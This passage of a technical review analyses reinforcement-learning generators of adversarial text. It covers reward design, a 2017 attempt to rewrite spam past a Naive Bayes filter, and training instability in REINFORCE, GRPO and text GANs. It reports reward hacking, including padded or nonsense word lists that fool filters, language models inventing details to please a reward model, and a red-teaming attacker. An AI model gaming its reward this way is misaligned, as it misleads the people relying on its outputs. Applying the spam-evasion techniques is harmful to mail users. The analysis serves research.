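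Gating also discards information about near misses. A similarity of 0.79 gets the same zero reward as a similarity of 0.1, so the generator gets no signal for moving closer to the threshold. If a few of a text's 48 candidate rewrites succeed, the average reward, which serves as the baseline, is above zero, and training makes the rejected rewrites less likely. If none succeed, the reward and the baseline are both zero, and the generator learns nothing about the attack from that text.

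Partial credit, which seems the obvious remedy, can also slow training. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analysed which outputs gain probability under policy-gradient training. In their simplest case, the push on an output follows the same rule as the exact gradient in the three-rewrite example. Suppose the generator copies its input 60% of the time for a reward of 0.5, writes a genuine adversarial example 0.1% of the time for a reward of 0.725, and has an average reward of 0.4. The push towards copying is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, while the push towards the genuine example is 0.001 × 0.325, about 185 times weaker. Shang and colleagues prove that mediocre outputs can hold up training like this for an arbitrarily long time. Giving those outputs a low reward, even an unfairly low one, as a gated reward does to copies, can then speed up learning.

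Their proofs assume a simplified policy, a single input and exact gradients. In experiments with language models, they found that rewarding partly correct answers can hurt if the starting model is noticeably more likely to produce those than fully correct ones. Generators of adversarial text usually start this way, since paraphrasing is easier than fooling a classifier. The same analysis suggests that rewarding a text too highly barely affects training for some time if the starting policy almost never writes it. This fits the slow drift that Vijayaraghavan and Roy saw after pretraining on paraphrases.

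### What a generator does to pass the tests

A gate removes only the exploits that its tests detect. Roth and colleagues had to adjust their reward repeatedly early in their research, and they catalogued what the generator did during training. They illustrate each behaviour with a negative film review: "safe conduct, however ambitious and well-intentioned, fails to hit the entertainment bull's-eye".

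| Behaviour | What happened to the review |
|---|---|
| Truncation | The text stops after "well-intentioned", so the verdict is missing |
| Very short output | Only "safe conduct." remains |
| Contradiction | "fails to hit" becomes "hit" |
| Double negative | "fails to hit" becomes "fails to fail to hit" |
| Contrast phrases | "although" opens the sentence and "nonetheless" closes it |
| Padding | "and" appears six more times at the end |
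| Irrelevant additions | The same phone number appears twice at the end |
| Mixed languages | "ambitious and" becomes "ambitieux et" |
| Broken grammar | Only four content words or phrases remain, with nothing joining them |

Some of these behaviours pass a test without serving its purpose. The truncated review doesn't contradict the original, so it passes a test for contradiction, but a reader can no longer tell that the verdict was negative. Other behaviours exploit weaknesses in the classifier that its owner might want to know about. Adding a phone number shouldn't change the sentiment of a review, and a reader would probably still call the result negative, though nobody would mistake it for ordinary writing.

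By trial and error, Roth and colleagues added two constraints to the three they had started with. The first requires the rewrite's length to be within 30 characters of the original's. This excludes the very short output and the truncated review, which is 43 characters shorter than the original. The six extra "and"s add only 24 characters, so other tests have to catch them. The second constraint forbids a contrast phrase such as "however" or "nonetheless" at the start or end of a rewrite, unless the original has it there. The generator had been using these phrases to soften sentences regardless of their true category. The researchers allowed the remaining behaviours where they passed the existing tests, reasoning that the reward can still be effective if such behaviours stay limited.

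The generator also learned phrases that shifted the predicted sentiment of many different texts, and inserted them repeatedly. This is an efficient way to increase the reward, because nothing in the reward encourages tailoring a rewrite to its input.

Three annotators checked whether texts that passed all five constraints and fooled the classifier had kept their original label, as a real adversarial example must. In outputs for 41 financial news sentences, 59% of the trained generator's successful texts kept the label. All of the untrained paraphrase model's did, but it produced far fewer. The annotators were co-authors, but they did not know which system had written each text.

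Kassem and Saad reported 72% for their generator, based on a sample of 36. Vijayaraghavan and Roy reported that 94.6% of the human labels matched the original labels on 100 successful examples. The studies used different texts, instructions and annotators, so these figures don't show which reward works best.

Kassem and Saad's automatic scores also hint at exploitation. For four of the five classifiers they attacked, the trained generator scored lower on embedding similarity, which was not in the reward, than the same paraphrase model without reinforcement learning. With the largest RoBERTa classifier, similarity fell from 78% to 71%, while mutual implication, which was in the reward, rose from 88% to 91%. Kassem and Saad attribute the low similarity to the weakness of that measure, but a generator that had learned to exploit quirks of the implication model could produce the same pattern.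 The averages may also cover different sets of texts, because the model without reinforcement learning produced unusable output on some datasets.

### Whether reward hacking is a form of instability

Training is unstable when the reward swings or falls instead of settling, or when the outcome depends heavily on the seed. Reward hacking can occur even when training is stable. The reward climbs and stays high because the generator has learned to produce what the formula rewards. In the worked case with an attack weight of 0.8, the string of innocent-looking words earns the highest reward, so a less noisy gradient would only lead the generator to it sooner.

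Recent work on language models trained from human preferences supports this view. Developers train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the policy to score well on it. The score usually becomes a less reliable measure of what people prefer. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) relates this to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Researchers detect the problem by scoring the same outputs with a second reward model not used in training and checking whether the two scores diverge. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the gap grows predictably as optimisation gets stronger. Methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model degrade similarly.

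Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, measured how much of the gain is real. They trained small language models against equally small reward models and used the average of two larger reward models as a stand-in for true quality. Their "capture index" is

1 − (gain in true quality) / (gain in the trained reward),

so it is 0 if the whole gain is real and 1 if none of it is. At the end of training it ranged from 0.41 to 0.66 across four pairings of policy and reward model. The trained reward rose steadily while true quality levelled off. In one run it peaked at step 370 of 600 and then stayed flat, with no significant fall. The researchers attribute the plateau to a penalty on drifting from the starting model.

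They also found that the exploits were specific to the reward model. Two of the reward models had the same accuracy on held-out data, and neither checked facts. One gave higher rewards to confident detail, and policies trained against it made up details about nonexistent prizes, companies or laws in 97% to 100% of test questions, averaged over three seeds. The other gave higher rewards to a show of diligence, and policies trained against it left 67% or 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, also averaged over three seeds, usually explaining how to look the answer up. Agreement with a user's wrong suggestions, which neither reward model penalised or particularly rewarded, hardly changed. Wang and colleagues conclude that training increases the faults that earn extra reward, while faults that the reward model merely fails to penalise persist at their old level.

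If the same holds for adversarial text, a similarity model's accuracy is a poor predictor of how a generator will exploit it, and two equally accurate models could lead to quite different kinds of bad rewrite. Generators may also exploit fixed cut-offs. Wang and colleagues penalized outputs whose score exceeded a second model's by more than a set amount, and found a small excess of outputs just under the limit. They call this only a first sign of evasion, but a similarity threshold of 0.8 creates a similar incentive to barely pass.

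Reward hacking can still produce what looks like instability. The string of innocent-looking words scores about 0.8 for any spam email at an attack weight of 0.8, because its reward hardly depends on the input. A generator that wrote this string for every input would show mode collapse while still maximising its reward correctly. Hacking may also cause training to break down. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies. The policy apologised persistently in response, and the optimisation then collapsed. This is a single case, but it means that collapse alone doesn't identify the cause. If the reward recorded during training was high when the outputs became repetitive, the reward formula is the more likely cause, and if it was low, the optimisation had probably failed.

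## The 2017 spam-filter experiment in which every run collapsed

The method's reputation for instability goes back to an attack on a spam filter that Wong published in December 2017. She blamed the collapse on GAN-style training, but her design and published figures make that explanation hard to support, although they don't single out another cause.

### The filter and the generator

The messages came from the Enron spam collection, which draws on the energy company's released email and contains 17,171 spam messages and 16,545 legitimate ones. This kind of generator takes a lot of computation to train when the vocabulary is large and the texts are long, so Wong reduced both. She kept only the first 30 tokens (words or punctuation marks) of each message, which is roughly the subject line and a sentence or two, and padded shorter messages to the same length. She then took the 3,000 most frequent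 tokens from each category, which gave 4,628 different tokens, and replaced all other tokens with a placeholder for unknown words.

The target classifier was a multinomial Naive Bayes model, a simple method that counts words and ignores their order. For each token, it compares how common the token is in legitimate mail and in spam, and it adds up the logarithms of these ratios:

L = log [P(legitimate) / P(spam)] + Σ log [P(wᵢ | legitimate) / P(wᵢ | spam)],

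where wᵢ is the i-th token of the message. The total L is the log-odds that the message is legitimate. The filter's confidence in "not spam" is 1 / (1 + e^(−L)), so a log-odds of 0 corresponds to a confidence of 0.5, and the filter calls anything below that spam. Wong chose this model after asking language-processing experts which kind real spam filters use most often. Even on the shortened messages it labelled 96.0% of the validation set correctly.

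Her generator was an LSTM, a neural network that processes text one token at a time and that most researchers used for text before transformers. She first trained it as an autoencoder for 1,000 passes over the same messages used to train the filter. When reinforcement learning began, the model had therefore learned to copy email but had never been trained on paraphrases.

For the main trial she used 1,717 spam messages that had not been used to train the filter or the autoencoder. She trained on them at each of her four attack weights, from 0.5 to 0.95. With batches of 10, one epoch (a full pass through the messages) took about 172 updates.

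### What the generator wrote before it collapsed

Wong read samples of the output during training and found two useful patterns. The generator replaced words typical of spam with related but less suspicious ones. At an attack weight of 0.95, for example, it turned "why pay more? get free life insurance quotes" into "why pay us? get your online insurance quotes". It also dropped suspicious words. In a message announcing that the reader had won a prize, it replaced "prize" with an exclamation mark.

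Some of these edits would not help a spammer. The generator often replaced a word such as "mail" with the placeholder for unknown words, which exists only in the shortened data. A spammer would have to use a real word instead. The filter would accept any word outside its vocabulary, but a reader might no longer understand the message. Other edits barely keep the meaning. A message that promised to make the reader "look younger" and lose weight became "my age l i ve a long times weight weeks", which Wong lists among the related substitutions.

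It is also unclear how much of this the generator learned from the reward. An autoencoder makes mistakes on messages it hasn't seen, and tends to replace rarer words with common ones. When the original is full of words that the filter associates with spam, almost any mistake makes the copy look more legitimate. Wong doesn't compare her examples with what the autoencoder wrote for the same messages before reinforcement learning, so some of the substitutions may be copying errors.

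None of the rewrites she sampled in this trial got a spam message past the filter. The filter's confidence in "not spam" rose, often by a large factor, but stayed below 0.5 in all but one of the printed examples. In that one, "smart spam control" became "enjoy internet control", but the filter had already mislabelled the original, and its confidence was 0.99 both before and after the rewrite.

Output quality then declined in every run, and the generator collapsed completely within one to four epochs, or about 170 to 690 updates. In that time it can have produced only a handful of rewrites of any one message. Wong searched briefly over learning rates and other settings but found none that prevented the collapse.

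### Three kinds of failure

Wong distinguishes three failures, and they did not all appear at the same point in training or under the same settings.

The generated text strayed furthest from the original meaning at the higher attack weights, where similarity made up as little as 5% of the reward. A notice about lottery winnings became "winning winning ! ! ! our teens health health promotions", which no longer mentions a lottery.

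Reward hacking became more common as training went on. The generator produced lists of words that the filter associated with legitimate mail, such as "consulting hourahead calculation terminated agenda ebiz". Many of these words come from Enron's business correspondence, and Wong calls the result "Enronese". A Naive Bayes filter is especially easy to exploit this way because it weighs each word regardless of its neighbours, so a meaningless list scores as well as a sentence containing the same words.

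Mode collapse was the last failure to appear, and it ended every run. In the example she prints, the word "subject" is followed by four exclamation marks and then more than twenty closing brackets. The earlier failures had produced varied text, some of which scored well with the filter. Once the generator produced only strings of this kind, she had nothing left to evaluate. She says this is why she could not measure the attack properly with the time and computing power she had.

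### A second trial on easier messages

Wong suspected that the task was too hard for the generator to learn from. The filter only counts words, and most spam in the collection has very different word counts from the legitimate mail, so a small change rarely affects how the filter classifies a message. She therefore ranked the 1,717 messages by the filter's confidence that they were spam and trained the generator on the 171 with the lowest confidence.

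The generator collapsed again, after "several" epochs. With so few messages, an epoch takes only about 17 updates, so even ten epochs would have been no more training than one epoch of the main trial. She judged the substitutions made before the collapse to be more complex and closer to real legitimate mail. She suggested training on easy messages first and moving to harder ones in stages, but did not test this.

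One message from this trial did get past the filter. The sender claimed to be the son of a late president, the usual opening of an advance-fee fraud. A run with an attack weight of 0.95 rewrote the message and raised the filter's confidence in "not spam" from 0.008 to 0.984. The rewrite reads in part "kind of of president - president president ceo". It no longer mentions the son or his late father, and it is doubtful that a reader would recognise the same fraud, so this is at best a borderline adversarial example.

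### How little reward an improvement earned

Judging by the confidence figures, the training signal was weak. In the example used earlier to compare reward formulas, confidence rose 25-fold, from 0.00008 to 0.002, but with equal weights this adds only about 0.001 to the reward. A fall of 0.01 in the similarity score would lower the reward by five times that amount.

The table below gives six of the rewrites Wong printed. The log-odds are calculated from her confidence figures, and the last column shows how much each rise in confidence would add to the reward at equal weights.

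| Message | Trial | Confidence in "not spam" | Log-odds | Added reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life insurance | Main | 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ to 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | −37.8 to −35.3 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Looking younger | Main | 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ to 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | −30.9 to −21.7 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Winning a prize | Main | 3 × 10⁻⁹ to 2 × 10⁻⁷ | −19.5 to −15.5 | 9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Investment offer | Easier messages | 0.004 to 0.010 | −5.5 to −4.6 | 0.003 |
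| Website tip | Easier messages | 0.08 to 0.13 | −2.4 to −1.9 | 0.025 |
| Son of a president | Easier messages | 0.008 to 0.984 | −4.8 to 4.1 | 0.488 |

The rewrites in the second and last rows changed the filter's log-odds by almost the same amount, 9.2 and 8.9. The last rewrite gained more than two billion times as much reward because it crossed the region around 0.5, where confidence changes most with log-odds. Far below that region, confidence barely changes. In 32-bit arithmetic, the usual precision for neural networks, adding 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ to a reward of about 0.5 doesn't change the stored number.

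These messages were typical. The investment offer started with a confidence of 0.004, even though it was among the tenth of messages that the filter found least spam-like. The other nine-tenths of the messages in the main trial must therefore have started at 0.004 or lower. For nearly all of its training data, the generator got almost no reward for moving in the right direction unless it went most of the way in one step.

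A reward based on the log-odds would have reflected this progress. It would also have strengthened the incentive to produce the lists of innocent words, because their score would no longer level off at 1. Such a reward would therefore need to be combined with a strict test of meaning.

### What could have broken the generator

The first of Wong's two explanations for the collapse is GAN-style training, but this can't be the cause because her filter was fixed. She says Li and colleagues saw the same instability, but their account of how training breaks down depends on a discriminator that keeps learning.

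Her second explanation is that rewards were too sparse. Once everything the generator writes scores badly, it receives repeated negative signals but no indication of what to write instead. The table does show that useful rewards were very rare. However, a flat reward mainly explains why a generator fails to learn the attack. It doesn't explain why one that could already copy email lost the ability to write it, especially when the similarity score should have rewarded copying. The trial on easier messages is also evidence against sparsity as the whole cause, because the generator collapsed even though some of those messages offered a usable signal.

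Several features of the setup could have caused the collapse even without an opponent. Wong updated the generator with Adam, a standard optimiser that divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. Small gradients therefore move the parameters about as far as large ones. If most of the differences in reward are noise, the generator's parameters drift.

Her running-average baseline may have made the problem worse. The latest reward contributed only 1% of each new value, so after a sudden fall in reward, the baseline would need about 69 steps to close half of the gap between it and the new reward level. In the meantime, nearly every rewrite would count as worse than usual, and each update would make the sampled text less likely without favouring any particular alternative. This would produce the run of negative signals she describes, even with a filter that never changed.

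Only the similarity score kept the generator near its starting point. Later systems usually penalize the generator for moving away from the original model, but this one did not. The score came from a network trained on real email, and nobody knows how such a network would rate a row of brackets.

Another possibility, which Wong doesn't consider, is that the collapsed text scored well. The filter adds up evidence token by token, so the 30-token message it would rate most likely to be legitimate is the token that most strongly indicates legitimate mail, repeated 30 times. A much weaker indicator could also score well if repeated. If closing brackets were only 1.5 times as common in legitimate mail as in spam, 25 of them would multiply the odds of "legitimate" by about 25,000. If the collapsed text did score well, the collapse would be the last stage of the earlier reward hacking.

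The brackets may equally have scored badly, as her explanation assumes. She doesn't report the filter's confidence or the similarity score for any of the failed outputs, or the reward during training. She did publish the code and the trained models, so anyone could check by running the filter on a row of brackets. Until someone does, the experiment isn't clear evidence of either a failed optimisation or a badly designed reward.

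### How far the result reaches

The collapse happened at all four attack weights, on both sets of messages and after changes to the learning rate. But the experiment used only one dataset, one simple classifier, one kind of generator and one kind of baseline. Wong didn't vary the features most likely to matter, such as the baseline or the absence of a drift penalty, so we can't tell from her runs which of them caused the collapse.

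She also did no systematic evaluation. Her account of what the generator learned is based on her own reading of sampled outputs, with no success rate and no ratings by other people. She doesn't say how often she repeated a setting with different seeds. She acknowledges most of these limits and calls the results encouraging but highly preliminary. For future work, she proposes penalizing repeated tokens, rewarding each token separately, and trying other classifiers and tasks. A repetition penalty would have prevented the rows of brackets, but the generator might still have written lists of innocent words.

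### How later papers cite the experiment

Two years later, Vijayaraghavan and Roy trained a similar generator against fixed classifiers and reported success. They describe the 2017 method as inspired by GANs and restricted to classifiers with two categories, but they don't mention that every run collapsed. The restriction is minor, since replacing "confidence in not spam" with 1 minus the confidence in the true label would extend the reward to any number of categories.

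In *ReinforceBug*, a paper for the 2021 NAACL conference, Sabir, Babar and Gaire wrote that Wong had shown GAN-based reinforcement learning algorithms to become unstable "after a few perturbations". This changes the finding in two ways. A perturbation is a change to a text, but the original runs lasted for hundreds of updates and thousands of rewritten messages before they collapsed. They also attributed the failure of one system, which was not a GAN, to a whole class of algorithms.

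Sabir and colleagues didn't test that claim, and their own attack also uses reinforcement learning. Their policy edits existing texts rather than writing sentences. It picks a word that matters to the classifier across a whole collection of texts, an operation such as a misspelling or a synonym, and one of the resulting replacements. The program then makes that change in every suitable text containing the word. They trained the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which keeps each new version of the policy close to the previous one. They chose PPO because there were many possible actions and they expected very large updates to make training unstable. They report that the attack succeeded 10% more often than TextFooler on average.

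Roth and colleagues give the account closest to Wong's original. They write that she reported "mode degeneracy, semantic divergence, and reward hacking", which are her three failures with one renamed. But they place her system among attempts that used GANs and autoencoders, which is only half right. They also remark that few researchers have pursued trained generators of adversarial text, "probably due to training difficulties", and give hers as the example.

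## Noisy gradients, rare rewards and peaked distributions

Training can fail even if the classifier never changes and only genuine adversarial examples earn a high reward. The generator learns only from the texts it samples. These may include no successful examples, or they may steer it early on towards a poor rewrite that it then keeps producing.

### When almost no rewrite succeeds

If one rewrite in 1,000 succeeds and each batch holds 10 rewrites, a batch has a 99.0% chance (0.999¹⁰) of containing no success. The attacker would need about 100 batches, or 1,000 queries, for each success.

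With a group-relative baseline, the generator learns nothing from the other 99 batches. Suppose the 10 texts are rewrites of the same input, and a success earns 1 and a failure 0. If all 10 fail, each reward equals the group average that GRPO subtracts, so every adjusted reward is zero and so is the update. The standard deviation is also zero, but a safeguard in the program prevents division by zero. The update is also zero if failures earn −1, or if all 10 rewrites succeed, because only differences within the group count. *ExTra* (2026) proves this and adds that if the program also uses a KL penalty, which penalizes moving away from the starting model, only that term remains. A run of failures then pulls the generator back toward that model.

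A rare success has a large effect on the update. With one success in a group of 10, the mean reward is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so the success gets an adjusted reward of 3 and each failure gets −0.33. The update depends mostly on a single text, which may have fooled the classifier with an edit that works on no other input.

A group is informative only if it contains both successes and failures. According to *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026), the learning signal is strongest when the success rate p is 50%, where the reward variance, p(1 − p), is largest. At one success in 1,000, the variance is 250 times smaller. The table shows how often a group has mixed results if every rewrite has the same chance of success.

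| Success rate | Groups of 10 with mixed results | Groups of 64 with mixed results |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.8% | nearly 100% |
| 10% | 65% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 47% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 6% |

Uniform groups are common even on tasks that suit the model. In *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained six language models on mathematical problems of medium difficulty, with eight answers per problem. The share of groups that gave no training signal ranged from 28% for the largest model to 45% for the smallest. Across 245 training configurations, final accuracy tended to be lower when this share was higher in the first 100 steps (a correlation of −0.79). Model size and problem difficulty varied between configurations and affect both the share and the accuracy, so the correlation doesn't show how much the missing signal lowered accuracy.

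The remedies for uniform groups differ in how much text they generate. On one model, plain GRPO reached 65.0% on a mathematics test, and discarding the uniform groups raised this to 67.1%. DAPO, which resamples until a group has mixed results, reached 68.3% but had to generate 1.8 times as much text. For an attacker, the extra text means extra queries. *EP-GRPO* (2026) lists other options, such as predicting which inputs will give uniform groups and skipping them.

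He and colleagues' own method reached 74.1% without generating more text. It includes invented rewards in the group mean, which puts the mean slightly above zero when every text in the group fails, so all of those texts become less likely. Wong blamed a similar run of negative signals for the collapse in 2017, but here it helped. When the researchers applied the method only to all-wrong groups, a smaller model's accuracy rose from 58.6% to 63.2%, averaged over five seeds. Repeated negative signals therefore needn't ruin a generator, at least over 500 steps with a strong pretrained model. The size of the gain is less certain, because plain GRPO lowered all six models' scores on an easier arithmetic test, which suggests that the training setup itself had problems.

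A generator can also overcome rare rewards if it succeeds often enough at the start. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained a language model to write prompts that make a second model give harmful answers. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the model made a group of 16 attempts at each of 96 requests. The median success rate rose from 4% early in training to 40% at the end, and the share of groups that provided a learning signal rose from 39% to 89%. These rates were measured against a changing target, because the second model was also learning.

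Tava's program was set to skip any update in which fewer than 64 texts, or four groups, carried a signal, but it never had to. At a success rate of one in 1,000, only one or two of the 96 groups would have carried a signal on average, and the program would have skipped most updates.

### A hit-or-miss reward that was not rare

In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Text Classification Neural Networks*, Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2018) used REINFORCE to repurpose fixed classifiers that returned only labels. In one experiment, a classifier that sorts questions by the kind of answer they need had to sort surnames by language instead.

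The researchers paired the labels in advance, so that "location" stood for Scottish and "human" for Portuguese. A small program then translated each surname into a string of words for the classifier to label. It drew each word from a table of probabilities that depended on five neighbouring letters of the surname. For "Murphy", it produced a meaningless string containing "world" and "city", which the classifier labelled "location". The reward was +1 for a correct label and −1 for a wrong one.

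For comparison, Neekhara and colleagues trained a version with full access to the classifier, replacing each discrete word with a smooth mixture of words so that gradients could pass through. The label-only version scored lower in all 15 combinations of classifier and task, by 2 to 27 percentage points and by 9 on average. It still learned the tasks, reaching 81% to 94% on the five-language surname task. They report that REINFORCE needed careful tuning to work, and expect better reinforcement learning methods to make training more stable.

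Their reward was coarse but not rare. The question classifier has six labels, so a program whose strings landed on labels at random would succeed about once in six tries, and a batch of 10 would contain at least one success 84% of the time. The strings also didn't have to make sense, as ordinary adversarial examples do.

The two largest gaps, both about 27 points, occurred with classifiers that sorted questions into 18 labels, which fits the idea that rarer successes hurt training. But a third classifier with the same labels and task had a gap of only 2 points. The published results give one accuracy per combination, so part of the difference may be chance. The experiment does show that an attacker who sees only labels can train a policy when the untrained policy already succeeds fairly often. A paraphrase generator facing an accurate classifier may not meet that condition.

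### Reinforcing what the generator already prefers

A pretrained generator favours a few tokens at each step, which keeps its output fluent but limits what training can discover. Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) argued in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* that training makes the tokens a model already favours even more probable, whether or not they are the best ones. They called this the peakiness effect.

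An initial simulation chose a single token from a vocabulary of 30,715, with starting probabilities from a real translation model. One target token earned a reward of 2, the other leading tokens earned 1, and the rest earned 0. REINFORCE made the target the most probable token within 100,000 steps only if the target had started in second place. It failed when the target started third or fourth, and when the target started lower, its probability hardly rose even after a million steps. The learning rate was already about 1,000 times higher than is usual in translation.

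This reward made the task harder because mediocre tokens received half the top score, and such partial credit can slow training. Choshen and colleagues note that the simulation converges faster when rewards centre on zero, as they do with a good baseline.

In a second simulation, every token received a reward of 1. The average update is then zero, but each individual update makes the sampled token more likely, so the program tends to sample it again. After one step, the average entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread, had fallen from 2.9 to 2.85.

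The researchers then trained a real German–English translation model with a reward based on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The model's test score rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they replaced the reward with a constant 1, the score rose to 30.72. Nearly all of the gain may therefore have come from a sharper distribution rather than from information in the reward. If that were true in general, a generator's results could improve without it learning anything about the classifier, and it would still fail to find unusual but effective rewrites.

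Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, could not reproduce the gain from a constant reward. They ran each setting three times. When they trained a model further on data it had already learned from, a constant reward moved BLEU only from 34.12 to 34.13, while the real reward with a running-average baseline brought it to 34.40. They then took a model trained on one collection of texts and adapted it to another, with these results:

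| Training | Increase in the top token's probability | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20.35 |
| Constant reward | 115% | 20.35 |
| Real reward | 89% | 22.62 |
| Real reward, temperature 1.2 | 79% | 21.58 |
| Real reward, temperature 0.8 | 95% | 23.82 |
| Real reward, running-average baseline | 95% | 24.53 |

The constant reward sharpened the distribution most but produced no improvement. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth made little difference, with an average gain of 0.09.

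Both teams found that training sharpens the distribution and that gains are small when the model has already learned from the same data. Kiegeland and Kreutzer suggest that these small gains explain why a constant reward could appear to match a real one. Their second setting is closer to an attack, since pretraining on paraphrases doesn't teach a generator what the classifier gets wrong. The comparison is still too favourable to the attacker, because BLEU gives most translations partial credit, while a gated attack reward may be zero for nearly every rewrite. Kiegeland and Kreutzer say that all their methods would fail from a random starting policy, because it would never sample a translation that received any reward.

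They also checked whether training could raise words that the model had ranked low. A higher sampling temperature moved more of the correct words out of the lowest rank. A baseline did too, because it lets training make a sampled word less likely, which frees up probability for others. However, a temperature of 1.2 changes the odds only modestly, so a token that was 900 times less likely than the most likely one is still about 290 times less likely. In the second setting, the higher temperature also gave worse translations.

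In *Rethinking Exposure Bias in Adversarial Language Modeling* (2019), Xu, Zhang and colleagues had more success with varied temperatures in a GAN-like system. Sampling at five temperatures between 0.5 and 1.5 raised a BLEU-based precision score from 13.8 to 22.4. Wider sampling may not account for the whole gain, because their discriminator was learning at the same time and they trained it to give higher scores to low-temperature text.

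A generator can learn to use the lower-ranked tokens that unusual rewrites require, but only after it has sampled them. If fooling the classifier requires one word with a probability of 0.001, the generator samples that word about once in 1,000 tries. If it requires two such words, the generator samples both together about once in a million tries.

### How early luck can fix the outcome

Runs with identical settings can end differently because their first few samples differ. The baseline, which is usually used to reduce noise, affects how likely this is. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) showed that it also controls how readily a policy concentrates on what it has already sampled. When the baseline b is low, r − b is positive for almost any text, so training reinforces whatever the policy samples first. With a high baseline, most samples lose probability and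 the policy continues to sample alternatives.

Chung and colleagues demonstrated this with a choice between three options, worth 1, 0.7 and 0. The starting policy chose the worst option 88% of the time and the best one 0.6% of the time. They calculated the baseline that gives the least noise, then shifted it up or down by 0.5. Both shifts produce the same amount of noise, but all 15 runs reached the best option with the higher baseline, while some settled on the option worth 0.7 with the lower one. Some runs also settled on the second-best option with the least noisy baseline, but none did when the baseline was the average reward, which is the more common choice.

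A second test used two options, worth 1 and 0, and a baseline of −1, so even the worthless option counted as +1. The researchers ran it 100 times at each of three step sizes. The policy ended on the worthless option in 5% of runs at the smallest step size, 14% at the middle one and 22% at the largest. A researcher who tried the middle step size with three seeds would see no failures 64% of the time.

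These experiments used natural policy gradient, a variant of REINFORCE that divides each update by the probability of the sampled option. Chung and colleagues prove that this method can stay on the wrong option forever. Ordinary REINFORCE eventually finds the right option when there are only two, but they observed that it can remain near the wrong one for a long time. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) analyses how programs get stuck in this way by examining how fast the probability of the other options would shrink if the program sampled the same option at every step. It shows that natural policy gradient can be guaranteed to reach the best policy if the average reward is used as the baseline. It also suggests that the baseline may help more by making the program commit less strongly to the options it samples than by reducing noise.

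The proofs cover a single choice with a few options, but several attack systems share the risky feature. Without a baseline, a similarity score in the reward makes training reinforce even harmless paraphrases. A slow running-average baseline like Wong's has a similar effect after rewards improve, because it stays too low for dozens of updates.

Chung and colleagues also prove that a policy reaches the best option with any bounded baseline if the program samples every option often enough and corrects the updates for that sampling. This is practical with three options, but a generator that can write 10³⁰ plausible sentences can't sample each of them often enough.

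### Clipped updates

Developers often limit the size of updates to keep training stable, but some limits work poorly when rewards are rare. Gradient clipping shortens any update that exceeds a set length. Choshen and colleagues advise against using it with REINFORCE because it violates the method's assumptions.

In the earlier example with three rewrites and no baseline, frequent small updates favoured the worst rewrite, and rare large ones corrected this. Capping the length of every single-sample update at 0.1 would change the average push on the worst rewrite from −0.084 to +0.002, so training would slowly favour it. With the baseline subtracted, the average push would stay negative under the same cap, at −0.042.

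PPO and GRPO use another kind of clipping, based on how much each token's probability has changed since the program sampled the batch. They can take several steps on the same batch, but at the common limit of 0.2, which Tava used, a good reward stops pushing a token's probability up once it has risen by 20%. A token at 0.5 can therefore reach 0.6 in one batch, but a token at 0.001 can reach only about 0.0012. It would need about 35 batches to reach 0.5, and the program would have to sample it in each one. DAPO sets the upper and lower limits separately, so a developer can relax the upper one.

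Tava used ratio clipping and the rule for skipping thin updates, and gradually raised the learning rate at the start of each training job. All three runs remained usable throughout, but Tava ran no comparison without these measures, so their contribution is unknown.

### Mismatched probabilities

Reinforcement learning for large language models often uses one program, built for speed, to generate text and another to compute gradients. Both should assign the same probability to each token, but numerical differences can make the probabilities differ. *LongCat-Next* (2026), a report on a multimodal language model, describes tokens with a probability above 0.4 during sampling and only about 0.01 during training, while the average difference for the other tokens in the same text was about 0.001. A single token with such a large gap could be enough to trigger a collapse, with entropy and gradient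 sizes rising sharply. Some attempted remedies only delayed the collapse by a few steps, while strict filtering kept the affected samples out of training.

This mismatch is so damaging because the REINFORCE proof assumes that the program samples tokens from the same distribution it uses to calculate the update. Suppose the program samples a token 40% of the time but calculates the update as if its probability were 1%. With a constant reward of 1, the updates to that token's logit should average zero. Instead they average 0.4 × 0.99 − 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.39, so the token becomes more likely even though every token earns the same reward. Subtracting a baseline can also change the average update, because the proof that it doesn't relies on the same assumption.

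*LongCat-Next* attributes the mismatch to hardware or numerical precision. *Beyond Precision* (2026) argues that the mismatch also grows during training and is closely tied to gradient noise. In its experiments, average response length surged before training became unstable, and a learning-rate schedule triggered by that surge stabilised training at several model sizes. On this account, noisy updates partly cause the mismatch, so fixing the arithmetic alone may not remove it.

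A mismatch between the generation and training software probably did not cause the collapse in 2017, since separate generation software became common only with much larger models. An attacker who trains a large generator now could have this mismatch even with a fixed classifier and a sound reward.

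## What changes when the classifier is trained at the same time

If the classifier is still learning, a text that scored well early in training may score badly later. Researchers train the classifier together with the generator either to make the generated text more realistic, as in a GAN, or to make the classifier harder to fool. Most of the evidence about convergence comes from text GANs, and early reports of their failure shaped the reputation of the whole method.

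### How the discriminator supplies the reward

A text GAN uses the REINFORCE cycle described earlier. The generator writes a text x, and the discriminator estimates the probability D(x) that a person wrote it, which serves as the reward. The program then trains the discriminator on human texts labelled real and new generated texts labelled fake, and the cycle repeats.

Training the discriminator raises the average of log D(x) over human texts plus the average of log(1 − D(x)) over generated ones. Suppose people write a certain text with probability h and the generator writes it with probability g. That text contributes h log D + g log(1 − D), which is largest when

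D = h / (h + g).

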